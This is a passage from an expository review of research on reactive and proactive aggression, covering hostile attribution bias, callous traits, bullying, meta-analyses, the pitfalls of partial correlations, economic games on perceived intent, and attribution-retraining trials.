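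Perry's group tested the other two claims in 1989 by asking children how much they would care about each outcome. Aggressive children in the third to sixth grades valued some of the rewards of aggression more, and cared less about the harm it would do and about being punished. All three claims therefore have some support for aggressive children in general.

A child may also fail to think of a consequence, which affects the choice as if that consequence had no chance of happening. In a 1988 study that Matthys and Schutter review, adolescents imprisoned for violent crimes thought of fewer consequences of aggression than highly aggressive high school students did, and those students thought of fewer than their less aggressive schoolmates.

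### Callous adolescents

Callous-unemotional traits are a lack of empathy and guilt, shallow emotions, and indifference to one's performance at school or work. If people harm others for gain partly because the harm doesn't bother them, these traits should be associated with proactive aggression. Among the detained girls, the traits had a standardised effect of .37 for proactive overt aggression and .02 for reactive overt aggression, after adjusting each kind of aggression for the other.

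An early study of 169 young offenders, *Callous/Unemotional Traits and Social-Cognitive Process in Adjudicated Youths* (Pardini, Lochman and Frick, 2003), seemed to support the claim about expectations. More callous offenders expected aggression to bring more rewards and dominance, and less punishment. In 2011, Dustin Pardini also asked delinquent adolescents about the victim's suffering. Callous adolescents were just as likely as others to expect the victim to suffer, but they cared less about it.

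*Differential associations of conduct disorder, callous-unemotional traits and irritability with outcome expectations* (Elowsky, Bajaj and colleagues, 2022) measured expectations and values separately in 193 people aged 10 to 18. Of these, 87 had conduct disorder, a diagnosis for persistent behaviour that violates other people's rights, and 106 had no psychiatric diagnosis. Participants imagined responding aggressively to seven provocations, such as being tripped. They rated, from 1 to 4, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would care about them.

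| Average rating | Conduct disorder | No diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Expects to feel guilty | 2.37 | 3.22 |
| Expects the victim to suffer | 2.70 | 2.92 |
| Expects to gain dominance | 2.32 | 2.09 |
| Expects to gain respect | 2.42 | 2.26 |
| Cares about being punished | 2.59 | 3.41 |
| Cares about the victim's suffering | 2.28 | 3.22 |
| Cares about gaining dominance | 2.15 | 2.07 |
| Cares about gaining respect | 2.51 | 2.55 |

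After adjustment for age, sex and IQ, the groups differed significantly on guilt, punishment and both questions about suffering, all of which are costs, but not on any of the gains. The questionnaire didn't ask about tangible rewards, such as a stolen phone, so it would have missed adolescents who expected them.

Elowsky and colleagues then examined callousness and irritability, meaning proneness to anger, in the same model. Callous adolescents cared less about punishment and the victim. Irritable adolescents, rather than callous ones, expected aggression to bring dominance and respect, and valued both. The researchers suggest that earlier studies may have linked callousness to a concern for dominance only because callous adolescents are often irritable too.

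This finding fits poorly with the idea that anger and calculation belong to different kinds of aggression. Dominance is a standard example of a proactive goal, but here it was associated with bad temper. The stories all began with a provocation, so these adolescents may have wanted to restore their standing after an insult, not to raise it. Even so, they expected hitting back to get them something they cared about. Similarly, in a 2010 experiment, young schoolchildren whom researchers had put in an angry mood focused more on instrumental goals than on getting along with the other child.

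If callous children mainly harm others for gain, the standard account gives no reason to expect them to see more hostile intent than their peers do. Hartmann, Ueno and Schwenck (2020), in *Attributional and attentional bias in children with conduct problems and callous-unemotional traits*, summarise three earlier studies with conflicting results. Paul Frick and colleagues found a stronger hostile bias only in boys with conduct problems and few callous traits, as the account would suggest. Maaike Cima and colleagues found more bias in the callous boys. A third study found no difference.

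Hartmann and colleagues also found no difference in hostile bias between 25 callous children with conduct problems, 25 less callous children with conduct problems and 50 other children. Callous boys showed more bias than callous girls, so differences in the share of boys might explain some of the disagreement between studies. Groups of 25 are also too small to detect a weak link reliably. Callous children are often reactively aggressive too, so finding a hostile bias among them would not show that the bias contributes to their proactive aggression.

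### Bullies and bully-victims

Bullying looks like a good test of the account. Some children bully others without being bullied themselves, and are often popular. Others, known as bully-victims, both bully and are bullied, and tend to have few friends. Many researchers have supposed that the first group is after status and that bully-victims are lashing out.

van Dijk, Poorthuis and Malti (2017) tested this in *Psychological processes in young bullies versus bully-victims* with 283 Dutch children aged four to nine. Classmates' nominations identified 31 bullies, 45 bully-victims and 67 uninvolved children. Teachers first rated how often each child did things like kicking or gossiping, then why, so that a high score for proactive motives wouldn't just reflect frequent aggression.

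Bullies and bully-victims had nearly the same motives. On a scale from 0 to 4, bullies averaged 1.50 for reactive motives and 1.02 for proactive ones, and bully-victims averaged 1.42 and 0.89. Teachers rated even the bullies as acting more often from anger than for gain. Contrary to the prediction, bullies also saw more hostile intent than bully-victims did, but this difference depended on three bullies with the highest possible score.

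van Dijk and colleagues report that the data favoured shared motives over distinct ones by a factor of 249. That figure mostly reflects how badly the distinct-motives model did. The shared-motives model did not fit well either until the researchers dropped one measure, whether children expected to feel happy after hurting someone. This was their closest measure of what a child gets out of aggression, and it was unrelated to bullying. Children who were never aggressive also automatically scored zero for both motives, which made bullies and bully-victims look alike in comparison with uninvolved children. The similarity between the two groups' own averages doesn't depend on any of this, although older children may differ more.

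If their motives are the same, something else must explain why bullies are better off socially. Van Dijk and colleagues suggest that bullies may simply be the children whose aggression works.

### Are the expectations accurate?

*Psychosocial Correlates of Reactive and Proactive Aggression among Protesters*, a study from Hong Kong, describes proactive aggressors as people who overestimate their power and underestimate the consequences of their actions. This view is common, but evidence that aggressive children expect more success than others doesn't establish it, because a strong boy and a weak one can expect different results and both be right.

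Cillessen and Hubbard tried to check the forecasts in *Instrumental and Social Outcome Expectations of High-Aggressive and Low-Aggressive Boys*. They asked 22 highly aggressive boys and 22 less aggressive boys how well aggression would get them what they wanted. The two groups gave similar answers about imaginary peers, but the highly aggressive boys expected more success with peers they knew.

Another 22 boys, of average aggressiveness, then rated how effective their own behaviour was with each group. They reported getting their way less often with the highly aggressive boys. This suggests that aggressive boys win more conflicts, and that their confidence comes from experience. The samples were small, and the evidence is indirect because nobody counted how often aggression succeeded.

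Bullying does seem to bring status. A 2023 meta-analysis that Matthys and Schutter describe found that adolescents who wanted to get ahead of their peers bullied more, and that those who bullied more were more popular but less liked. So a bully who expects status is often right, but whether bullying benefits him overall depends on how much he minds being disliked.

### Cause or result

When expectations about aggression are accurate, it is harder to tell whether they cause the aggression or result from it. If Leo takes a ball by force and nobody stops him, he'll expect the next shove to work, which may make him more likely to try it. Gerald Patterson's coercion theory, from 1982, describes a similar process within families, in which a child learns that aggression makes unpleasant treatment stop and so uses it again. Leo's answers to a later questionnaire would show that he expects aggression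 to work and is often aggressive, but not which came first.

A third factor could also produce both the aggression and the expectation that it will work. A boy who is bigger than his classmates will win more fights and expect to win them. Persuading him that shoving doesn't work would not change his behaviour for long, because his next shove would probably succeed.

Studies that follow children over time suggest that influence runs both ways. In a study of 12- to 14-year-olds by Tiina Ojanen and Danielle Findley-van Nostrand, aggression predicted later gains in popularity, and popularity predicted later aggression, among those who cared most about status and power. The year-long study of disliked classmates is better evidence that thoughts come before aggression, but it found this only when the dislike lasted.

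Matthys and Schutter describe research by Blair that raises a different doubt about children with conduct disorder. These children's brains respond less to reward, and their choices depend less on whether an action is likely to bring reward or punishment, so their aggression may be less calculated than it looks. A child like this could say that hitting people gets results, and be right, even if that isn't why he hits them.

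## Does the difference hold when many studies are pooled?

Pooled studies confirm that children who see more hostile intent are somewhat more aggressive. They give much weaker support to the idea that this link is limited to reactive aggression. The two best-known meta-analyses didn't test that idea because they excluded data on proactive aggression. A newer one compared the two kinds and found that the link was stronger for reactive aggression but not exclusive to it. The sharp distinction that summaries of the field often describe results largely from a statistical adjustment in the original studies.

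A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, giving more weight to the larger ones. That should help here, since most of the original studies were too small to tell a weak link from no link. But a meta-analysis can only compare the kinds of aggression that researchers include in it.

### Leaving out the proactive children

In 2002, Bram Orobio de Castro and colleagues pooled 41 studies with 6,017 children and found an average correlation of .17 between hostile attribution and aggression. They left out groups of purely proactively aggressive children because, in theory, hostile attribution should have no link with aggression in those groups. Leaving them out makes sense for estimating the link where it ought to exist. But it assumes that the two kinds of aggression differ in this way, so the .17 can't be evidence that they do.

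The 2002 data did allow an indirect test. In four of the studies, the original researchers had excluded proactively aggressive children, so the aggressive children who remained should have been more purely reactive. If hostile attribution is linked only to reactive aggression, these four studies should show a stronger link than the others. Their link was weaker, at .08 compared with .19 in the other studies.

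That is the reverse of the prediction, but four studies are weak evidence. Results in this field vary so widely that the average of so few can be low by chance. The four may also have differed from the rest in ways that lowered their average, whatever kind of aggression the children showed. The 2002 analysis found stronger links in children referred for treatment, children aged 8 to 12, children rejected by their peers, and studies that didn't control for intelligence. Videos and pictures gave weaker links than stories read to or by the child.

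### The 2019 update

*Hostile Intent Attribution and Aggressive Behavior in Children Revisited* (Verhoef, Alsem, Orobio de Castro and colleagues, 2019) brought the total to 111 studies, with 219 results and 29,272 children. The link had an overall Cohen's d, the gap between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations, of 0.33, equivalent to a correlation of about .16. The 2002 figure on the same scale was 0.35, so adding 75 studies hardly changed it.

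Journals may prefer studies that find an effect, which can inflate an average like this one. Any bias here seems to run the other way. Results from unpublished work such as dissertations averaged 0.54, compared with 0.31 for published results, although only 16 results were unpublished.

Verhoef and colleagues had predicted a stronger link for reactive aggression than for aggression in general. They got 0.36 and 0.33, a gap that chance alone would produce about six times in ten. The gap also changes direction with the type of sample:

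| Sample | Link with reactive aggression (d) | Link with aggression in general (d) |
|---|---|---|
| All samples | 0.36 (26 results) | 0.33 (193 results) |
| Ordinary children | 0.40 (15 results) | 0.26 (111 results) |
| Children with extreme aggression scores, not referred for treatment | 0.27 (10 results) | 0.41 (55 results) |
| Children referred for treatment | 0.62 (1 result) | 0.42 (27 results) |

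The figures lean in the direction the standard account predicts among ordinary children, but in the opposite direction among children with extreme scores. The 0.62 comes from a single sample of 82 children. Analysing each type of sample separately led to the same conclusion as analysing the whole set.

This does not quite refute the standard account. When a study had measured both kinds of aggression, Verhoef and colleagues used only the reactive data, for the same reason as in 2002, so they compared reactive aggression with a mixture that already contained it. An example with invented numbers shows how little such a comparison can reveal.

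Suppose hostile attribution correlates at .20 with reactive aggression, the two kinds of aggression correlate at .65, and a general aggression score is an equal mix of the two. If hostile attribution is related to proactive aggression only through this overlap, it will correlate with proactive aggression at .20 × .65 = .13. Its correlation with the general score will then be

(.20 + .13) ÷ √(2 + 2 × .65) ≈ .18

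The strictest version of the standard account predicts that hostile attribution correlates at .20 with reactive aggression and .18 with aggression in general. Its complete opposite, in which hostile attribution is linked equally to both kinds at .20 each, predicts .20 and about .22 by the same formula. The 2019 figures, converted to correlations, are .18 and .16. That gap is about what the standard account predicts, but it is far too small to tell the two possibilities apart because the studies differ in so many other ways.

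Verhoef and colleagues offer a similar explanation. Most aggressive children show some reactive aggression, so many of the "general" samples may have been reactive or mixed. They add that the link is stronger in more severely aggressive children, and that only one of the 26 reactive results came from children in treatment. Both points are reasonable, but they also mean that this meta-analysis can't be used as evidence for or against the standard account.

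The researchers couldn't solve the problem by adjusting for the other differences between studies, because only 74 of the 219 results had the information needed to analyze those differences together, and some features nearly always or never occurred together. About 69% of the variation in the results came from differences between studies, and much of it remains unexplained.

### Reviews that compared both kinds

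In a 2018 systematic review of research on children and adolescents, Martinelli and colleagues found that hostile attribution was linked more consistently to reactive aggression than to proactive aggression. This supports the standard account better than a comparison that leaves out proactive aggression would. But a link can be more consistent across studies without being much stronger.

If hostile attribution truly correlated at .20 with reactive aggression and .12 with proactive aggression, then out of 100 studies with 100 children each, about 50 would find a statistically significant link with reactive aggression and about 20 would find one with proactive aggression. Someone reading the studies would see a fairly regular link with reactive aggression and mostly failures to find one with proactive aggression, even though the true correlations differed by only .08.

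A more recent meta-analysis did average the results for each kind of aggression. It included 118 studies, from a literature search in 2023, on how aggression relates to hostile attribution or to children's attachment to their parents. Hostile attribution was more strongly associated with reactive than with proactive aggression. This is the most direct pooled evidence for a difference, and it counts against the view that hostile attribution is simply a feature of aggressive people in general.

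The pooled results still don't show that hostile attribution is linked only to reactive aggression. The comparison was exploratory, and the meta-analysis excluded offenders and people with special psychological problems, so we can learn little from it about the most violent groups. Its overall correlation between hostile attribution and aggression, .30, is much higher than the older figure of .17, partly because it was corrected for measurement error, which raises correlations. The increase therefore isn't good evidence that the link has grown.

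The evidence for adults is more limited. The review by Klein Tuente and colleagues described the studies without averaging their results, so it gives no pooled figure for either kind of aggression.

Pooled studies also show a difference for another predictor, trouble controlling one's emotions. In the meta-analysis *Emotion Regulation and Aggression*, it correlated at .25 with aggression, and more strongly with reactive than with proactive aggression. This fits the idea that reactive aggression is the angry kind. The result also comes partly from overlap between the questionnaires, because a person who has temper tantrums will score high on both reactive aggression and trouble controlling emotions.

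### How a small difference becomes a clean split

Many original studies report a link with reactive aggression and none with proactive aggression, even though the pooled difference may be small or uncertain. Much of the explanation is that reactive and proactive aggression scores are strongly correlated.

In a 2007 meta-analysis of 51 samples, with 17,965 children and adolescents, the average correlation between reactive and proactive aggression was .64. It varied widely by method, from .70 in questionnaires to .45 in laboratory games and .20 when observers counted separate acts. In one study that used two methods on the same children, the correlation was .83 in teachers' questionnaires and .05 in observers' counts.

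Teachers who fill in a questionnaire may give an aggressive child high marks on every item, regardless of the motive it describes. In one study, researchers explained the distinction to the teachers beforehand and still found a correlation of .82 between reactive and proactive scores. But the gap between questionnaires and observation could also be real, because teachers rate a child's behavior overall while observers classify single acts, and the same child can lash out one day and take somebody's lunch the next. The observers' figure is also less certain than the questionnaire figure, since it comes from three studies of children no older than nine.

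Researchers usually account for the overlap by calculating partial correlations. Suppose 200 children answer questions about ambiguous provocations and their teachers rate both kinds of aggression. Hostile attribution correlates at .20 with reactive aggression and at .12 with proactive aggression, and the two kinds of aggression correlate at .65 with each other. Using the formula given earlier, the partial correlations are about .16 for reactive aggression and −.01 for proactive aggression.

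Children who see more hostile intent tend to have somewhat higher ratings for reactive aggression (the raw .20) and slightly higher ratings for proactive aggression (the raw .12). Among children with the same proactive rating, those who see more hostile intent still tend to be more reactively aggressive (the adjusted .16). Among children with the same reactive rating, seeing more hostile intent is practically unrelated to proactive aggression (the adjusted −.01).

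With 200 children, the .16 would be statistically significant and the −.01 would not, so a researcher could correctly report that hostile attribution had a unique link only with reactive aggression. But the raw correlations differ by .08, and with this sample a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in six. The researcher would need more than 800 children to have an 80% chance of detecting it directly.

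The adjusted figure for proactive aggression also depends on which method the researcher uses. The table keeps the raw correlations at .20 and .12 and changes only the overlap between the two kinds of aggression:

| Correlation between the two kinds | Where an overlap like this occurs | Partial correlation, reactive | Partial correlation, proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| .20 | Observers' counts | .18 | .08 |
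| .45 | Laboratory games | .16 | .03 |
| .70 | Questionnaires | .16 | −.03 |
| .80 | Some teacher ratings | .17 | −.07 |

A study that relied on observers would report a weak link between hostile attribution and proactive aggression. One that relied on teachers might report a slightly negative link, which would make proactively aggressive children seem unusually trusting. The raw links between hostile attribution and aggression would be the same in both studies.

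Adjusting for the overlap gives the right answer if proactively aggressive children see more hostile intent only because many of them are also reactively aggressive. But if seeing hostile intent contributes to both kinds of aggression, the adjustment can hide part of its effect on one of them. We can't tell from the correlations which is true.

A difference in how accurately the two scales measure aggression could produce the split by itself. Suppose there were just one kind of aggression, and the "reactive" ratings correlated at .95 with its true level while the "proactive" ratings correlated at .68, perhaps because teachers noticed angry outbursts more easily than quiet bullying. If hostile attribution correlated at .20 with the reactive ratings, it would correlate at about .14 with the proactive ones. After each set of ratings was adjusted for the other, the correlations would be .14 and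 .02, so hostile attribution would seem to go with only one kind of aggression.

Lynam, Hoyle and Newman (2006), in *The Perils of Partialling*, raise the further objection that the adjustment changes what a score measures. They use reactive and proactive aggression as one of their main examples, and note that many conclusions about the two kinds, including the one about hostile attribution, depend mainly on partial correlations. The teacher scales behind those conclusions usually correlate with each other at .60 to .80.

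Removing the overlap between two scales takes away 25% of the variation in each score if they correlate at .50, and 81% if they correlate at .90. The adjustment removes mostly reliable variation, because random errors in one scale are unrelated to random errors in the other. Lynam and colleagues calculate that if two scales each have a reliability of .80 (where 1 means no random error) and correlate at .75, the adjusted scores have a reliability of only .54. Researchers may not notice this drop, though they would hesitate to use a questionnaire with such low reliability.

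They also compared raw and adjusted scores in a sample of 696 prison inmates, using measures of aggression and psychopathy. The two versions of a scale were often very different, both in how their items correlated with each other and in how they related to other scales. A finding about the adjusted score therefore may not apply to reactive aggression as teachers, parents or psychologists understand it. Once everything it shares with proactive aggression is removed, a reactive score may have more to do with temper than with hurting people.

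Lynam and colleagues don't reject the method altogether. They describe a classic example in which a test of mechanical ability predicted pilots' performance better once researchers adjusted for verbal ability. The mechanical test had written instructions, so it partly measured reading, and the adjustment removed that part. The researchers knew what the two tests shared and why it was a nuisance. Nobody has shown that what reactive and proactive aggression share, which includes harming someone, is a nuisance in the same sense.

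### Stories, real peers and loud noises

The average may also be modest because most children in these studies aren't actually provoked. About 98% of the results in the 2019 meta-analysis came from made-up situations. Verhoef and colleagues expected hostile attribution to matter more in situations that stir up emotion, and they used the way the provocation was presented to roughly estimate how much emotion it would stir up.

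| How the child encountered the provocation | Link with aggression (d) | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| Real peer | 1.33 | 3 |
| Story the child read | 0.44 | 30 |
| Story the child heard | 0.36 | 82 |
| Computer game with a supposed peer | 0.36 | 2 |
| Story the child heard, with pictures | 0.27 | 32 |
| Doll play | 0.27 | 3 |
| Pictures | 0.25 | 7 |
| Video | 0.23 | 35 |

The figure for real peers is equivalent to a correlation of about .55. This is far above the figure for every other method, and the differences are significant. But it comes from only two studies, with a total of 57 children. Both used samples with extreme aggression scores, which could also have raised the figure.

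If the studies with real peers are left out, the table doesn't show that emotion strengthens the link. Videos gave one of the weakest links and reading gave the strongest of the made-up situations, although a video of a boy being shoved should be at least as upsetting as a few printed sentences about it. The computer game was live and competitive, but its link was no stronger than the one for listening to a story. Verhoef and colleagues suggest that children playing a racing game may have seen the other player's behaviour as fair. That may be right, but they proposed it after the results were known, and it covers only one study.

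Reactive aggression needs a provocation, so studies that use stories instead of real provocation might underestimate its link with hostile attribution more than they do for proactive aggression. The difference between the two kinds of aggression, which barely shows in the pooled data, could then be larger on a playground. The 2019 analysis can't test this because it has three results from real encounters, none of them for proactive aggression.

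Ignazio Puzzo and colleagues did provoke people in *The Independent and Combined Roles of Attentional and Interpretative Biases* (2026), the small study of adults in which hostile interpretations were associated with self-described aggression but not with aggressive behaviour. Participants believed they were racing an opponent to press a key. Before each round, they chose how loud and how long a noise the opponent would hear after losing, and then saw what the opponent had chosen for them. The noises the opponent chose became louder and longer over the game. Participants also rated how well hostile and innocent explanations fitted ambiguous situations, and took a test of how readily they noticed angry faces in a rapid stream of pictures.

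People who readily noticed angry faces chose more noise, but this link was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run. The evidence for a combined effect of noticing angry faces and seeing hostile meanings was stronger. When the opponent was most provoking, people who readily noticed angry faces chose more noise only if they also tended to see hostile meanings. This fits the first two steps of the social information processing model, in which a person has to notice a cue before reading hostility into it. A study that measured only interpretation would have found no link with behaviour, which may be one reason why the pooled link is weak.

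The evidence that provocation made the difference is weak, though. The combined effect was significant when provocation was high (0.62) and not when it was low (0.33), but each estimate had a standard error above 0.2, so the true effects may not differ. The provocation also had little effect. On ten-point scales, average volume rose from 3.5 to 3.9 and average duration from 3.3 to 3.8. Only the change in duration was significant, and only on a one-sided test, which tests for change only in the expected direction.

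The noise task doesn't separate reactive from proactive aggression either. Someone who answers a loud blast with a louder one may be angry, or may be trying to make the opponent choose a quieter noise next time.

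## What happens when perceived intent or the payoff is changed?

Experiments show that knowing nobody chose to harm them makes people retaliate far less. People also retaliate less when they lose more by it or when it doesn't hurt the other person, so provoked people respond to payoffs too. It is unclear whether teaching children to see less hostility in others reduces only their reactive aggression. The trials that concentrate on intent don't report results for both reactive and proactive aggression, and a broader programme that measured both reduced both.

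Correlations can't settle these questions, even when researchers follow the same child over time. In *Capturing mechanisms of change*, Alsem, Keulen and colleagues (2022) had 223 Dutch children aged 7 to 12 fill in a short report each week for four weeks. Children reported more aggression in weeks when they also reported more hostility from others (standardised effect .30). But to measure hostility, the researchers asked each child whether people had been mean to them or had wanted to bother them. A boy whose classmates really did pick on him that week would score high without any bias, and he would also have more reason to fight. Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide who receives which provocation.

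### The same loss from a person and from dice

In Dodge's 1980 experiment with the ruined puzzle, no boy retaliated when the damage seemed accidental. But in that version the other boy had been trying to help, so some boys may have spared him out of gratitude.

Games with money give a cleaner comparison, because a player's move can be chosen by a random device, which has no intentions. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008), in *Testing theories of fairness*, used a game in which two players start with 12 points, each worth one Swiss franc. The first player can take up to six points from the second player or give them up to six, and the experimenter triples any gift. The second player can then send points back as a reward or pay to punish. Each point spent on punishment takes three from the first player. The game is played only once, so punishing the first player can't bring better treatment later.

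For 33 of the second players, the first player decided how much to take or give. For the other 23, the experimenter rolled two dice in front of them to determine this, and the first player still kept anything taken. The odds of each result matched how often people had made that choice in an earlier run of the game. Both groups saw those figures, so neither had reason to expect harsher treatment.

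| Points taken from the second player | Average loss imposed when the first player chose | Average loss imposed when the dice chose |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8.1 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

When the first player chose, 55% of the second players punished at least one of the possible takings, compared with 22% when a dice roll determined the choice. Roughly a quarter of those who faced a deliberate taking of six points spent all six of their remaining points on punishment, the most they could, which left both players with nothing. The median response to the dice roll was to do nothing.

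Both groups faced the same loss and the same price for punishing, so the difference shows that perceived intent affects retaliation. But some people did punish players who had merely been lucky with the dice. Falk and colleagues take this as evidence that people also care about unequal outcomes. The punishment of lucky players also fits Berkowitz's view that an unpleasant experience alone can make someone aggressive.

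The size of the difference is less certain, because second players had to say in advance how they would respond to every possible move. Falk and colleagues note that people might become angry about bad luck only once it happens to them, in which case this method would exaggerate the effect of intent.

Earlier evidence came from the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If it is rejected, both get nothing. In 1995, Sally Blount found that people were more willing to reject an unfair split if it came from a person than from a random device. Falk and colleagues point out two weaknesses in that study. People who faced a human proposer also had to decide what they would offer as the proposer, while those who faced the random device did not. The experimenters also made up the offers in one condition, and some participants may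 have noticed.

People also judge intent by what else the other person could have done. In another experiment by Falk and colleagues, proposers could offer to keep eight points and give the responder two. When the alternative was an equal split, 44% of responders rejected this offer. When the alternative was ten points for the proposer and none for the responder, only 9% did. Responders who rejected the offer gave up two points in both cases. Falk and colleagues suggest this is why politicians and business leaders like to say they have no alternative.

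Studies comparing responses to human and computer offers are less consistent. In *Money talks*, a 2014 study of 28 people, participants rejected 34% of human offers and 18% of computer offers, averaged over fair and unfair offers. But in *Agency matters! Social preferences in the three-person ultimatum game*, which added a third player who had no say, responders accepted 52% of human offers and 53% of computer offers. Even when an offer was unfair only to the responder, the median acceptance rates were close, at 33% for human offers and 29% for computer offers.

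A computer is also a poor substitute for an innocent person. If nobody receives the computer's share, rejecting its offer hurts no one, and people may accept it for that reason rather than because the computer lacks bad intentions. The dice experiment is better evidence on intent because a real person gained from the dice and could lose from the punishment.

### Teaching boys to consider accidents

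The dice experiment shows that people respond to information about intent, but it doesn't show that aggressive children are aggressive because they misjudge intent. Sam could respond to a bump as other boys would if they thought it was deliberate, yet get into fights for some other reason, such as having rougher classmates. A direct test is to reduce the bias and see whether aggression falls.

In 1993, Cynthia Hudley and Sandra Graham tried to change how boys judged other children's intent. *Reducing Aggressive Behavior and Increasing Motivation in School* (Hudley, Graham and Taylor, 2007) describes the trial. The researchers randomly assigned 108 African-American elementary school boys, some aggressive and some not, to 12 lessons on judging intent, a placebo course or no course. In one lesson, the boys spent two days watching the playground as "intention detectives" and collecting evidence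 about what other children meant to do. In another, they acted out mishaps such as spilt milk and listed possible causes.

After the lessons, the trained boys saw less hostile intent in imaginary provocations, reported less anger and were less in favour of hitting back. The researchers also had the aggressive boys work with a partner on a puzzle that they couldn't solve. The trained boys were less likely to think that the partner had made them fail on purpose. Teachers, who didn't know which course each boy had taken, rated only the trained aggressive boys as less aggressive than before.

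That is good evidence that the course worked, at least in the short term, but weaker evidence that it worked by changing perceived intent. The lessons also taught boys how to respond without aggression, and that assuming an accident would keep them out of trouble with teachers and parents. The course therefore changed what boys expected from hitting back as well as how they interpreted a bump, and either change could have made them less aggressive.

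The accounts of the trial also disagree about discipline. *Attribution Retraining and Behavior Change among Highly Aggressive and Nonaggressive African-American Boys* (Hudley, 1994) reports that the aggressive boys who took the course were less likely to face disciplinary action. Hudley, Graham and Taylor report no effect on the overall pattern of discipline, but note that the school records included offences such as truancy, which the lessons did not address. The 1994 paper reports a sample of 101 boys, so the two accounts may cover slightly different data.

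*Attributional Bias and Reactive Aggression* (Hudley and Friday, 1996) describes a larger trial with 384 boys, aimed specifically at reactive aggression. Classroom aides taught the lessons instead of graduate students. Trained aggressive boys again saw less hostile intent, and Hudley and colleagues report that they still saw less than the comparison groups a year later. But teachers rated the boys' self-control, not their aggression, and those ratings did not differ significantly between the groups.

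Hudley and colleagues then counted how many boys had moved closer to the average nonaggressive boy than to the average aggressive one. This was true of 43% of the trained boys, compared with 21% of those who took the placebo course and 18% of those who took no course. These figures are encouraging, but the researchers made this count after the ordinary comparison had found no significant difference.

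### Computer training

Computer training targets interpretation more narrowly. In cognitive bias modification, a program steers people towards harmless explanations of many ambiguous situations. AlMoghrabi, Franken and colleagues (2021), in *CBM-I Training and Its Effect on Interpretations of Intent, Facial Expressions, Attention*, assigned 120 students to positive, negative or control training. Positive training made judgements of intent more benign than control training did. Negative training made them more hostile, but no more so than control training did. Neither had a detectable effect on aggression.

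Nouran AlMoghrabi and colleagues later combined 16 randomised studies with 1,449 participants in *The effects of cognitive bias modification on hostile interpretation bias* (2024). On average, training reduced hostile interpretations (d = −0.62) and, to a lesser extent, aggression (d = −0.28). The effect on aggression was significant only when people reported their own behaviour. By other measures it was small, and it fell to zero when the researchers left out one study with an unusually large effect. Self-reports are weak evidence here because people who have just been trained to choose friendly explanations can guess what the researchers hope to hear.

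Another meta-analysis, from 2023, concluded that this kind of training does work as a treatment for aggression. *One research question, two meta-analyses, three conclusions* (van Dijk, AlMoghrabi and Leijten, 2024) attributes the disagreement partly to different definitions of the training and different measures of aggression. It concludes that the training can change interpretations in an experiment but is not an effective treatment for aggression by itself. Results also vary between individual trials. One found less aggressive behaviour after training but no change in self-reported aggression, the reverse of the usual pattern.

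The training changed interpretations only on tests that resembled the training, so these disappointing results don't show that hostile attribution has no effect on aggression. If a student learns to give friendly answers on a screen but still takes offence in a corridor, the training hasn't changed the judgement that is supposed to affect aggression, and we learn little from the experiment about what would happen if it had.

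A treatment can reduce both hostile attribution and aggression without one causing the other, especially if it also teaches children to calm down or ask an adult for help. Researchers sometimes describe the treatment evidence more confidently. *Rumination Mediates the Relation of Hostile Attribution to Psychological Maladjustment Among Adolescents*, from 2025, cites several treatments that reduced hostile attribution and then aggression, along with one exception.

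### Did training reduce only reactive aggression?

The standard account predicts that teaching children to see hostile intent less often will make someone like Sam less aggressive but have little effect on Leo. Testing this requires separate scores for reactive and proactive aggression, because a fall in overall aggression would fit either this account or the opposite view, that hostile attribution contributes to both kinds.

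According to Hudley's 1994 abstract, teachers rated the trained aggressive boys as less reactively aggressive, but the abstract gives no result for proactive aggression. In the larger trial, teachers rated self-control, which doesn't distinguish the two kinds of aggression, and the pooled effect of computer training is an effect on aggression in general.

Researchers measured both reactive and proactive aggression in a trial of a shortened version of Coping Power, a school programme that teaches anger control and social problem-solving. They followed children for three years from the fifth grade, and both kinds fell in teachers' reports. The programme changes too many things at once for the trial to show which of them mattered. The result does show that a treatment can reduce proactive as well as reactive aggression, although teachers who notice a child behaving better may lower every rating.

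A better test would give some children lessons on intent and others lessons on consequences. Observers who don't know which lessons each child took would then count both kinds of aggression. If the standard account is right, the lessons on intent should mainly reduce angry retaliation, and the lessons on consequences should mainly reduce aggression for gain.

### Do provoked people respond to price?

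If reactive aggression were a blind outburst, the consequences of retaliating shouldn't affect it much. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, a 2023 study, compared the ordinary ultimatum game with a version in which the proposer keeps their share even if the responder refuses the offer. Refusing costs the responder the same in both games but hurts the proposer only in the ordinary one. The proposers didn't know which game they were playing, so their offers didn't differ between the two.

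Responders refused 33.3% of unfair offers in the ordinary game and 6.5% when refusing could not hurt the proposer. About four-fifths of the refusals therefore seem to have depended on hurting the proposer. A responder who only wanted to vent anger, or to avoid the indignity of accepting a bad offer, could have refused in either game. According to the study, emotion may still be involved, since people might feel angrier when they can do something about an unfair offer.

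*Money talks* varied the amount of money at stake. Unfair offers gave participants a fifth of the money, and participants rejected 56% of these offers when the stakes were low and 38% when they were high. This suggests that provoked people retaliate less when it costs them more, although raising the stakes also raises the proposer's loss, which is always four times the responder's.

Expected value can show why the stakes might still matter. Suppose a responder gets satisfaction worth 3 points from punishing an unfair proposer, however much the proposer loses. Rejecting 2 points out of 10 is then worth 3 − 2 = 1, so the responder rejects. Rejecting 4 points out of 20 is worth 3 − 4 = −1, so the responder accepts. If the satisfaction doubled along with the proposer's loss, rejecting the second offer would be worth 6 − 4 = 2, and the responder would still reject. The fall in rejections suggests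 that, for some people, satisfaction grows more slowly than the amount they give up by rejecting.

Several other studies, done in the 1990s, compared ultimatum games for $5 or $10 with games for $30 or $100, and most found little difference in how often people rejected offers. Each sample may have been too small to detect a moderate effect, but these results are a reason not to rely heavily on one study of 28 people.

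Even so, angry people seem to respond to payoffs too, which makes their contrast with calculating people less sharp. In the dice experiment, intent changed retaliation while the cost of retaliating stayed the same. In the game with the immune proposer, people retaliated less when it could no longer hurt the proposer. Both results fit the view that a person who feels wronged places a value on hurting the wrongdoer and weighs it against the cost. Learning that the harm was an accident reduces that value.

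This applies best to people who have time to think. The participants in these games sat at computers with modest sums at stake, and those in the dice experiment made their decisions before anyone had taken anything from them. A boy who spins round and punches whoever touched his shoulder may not deliberate at all. The games also don't vary the chance that somebody will punish the retaliator, so we can't tell from them whether a watching teacher would deter him.

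### What about unprovoked harm?

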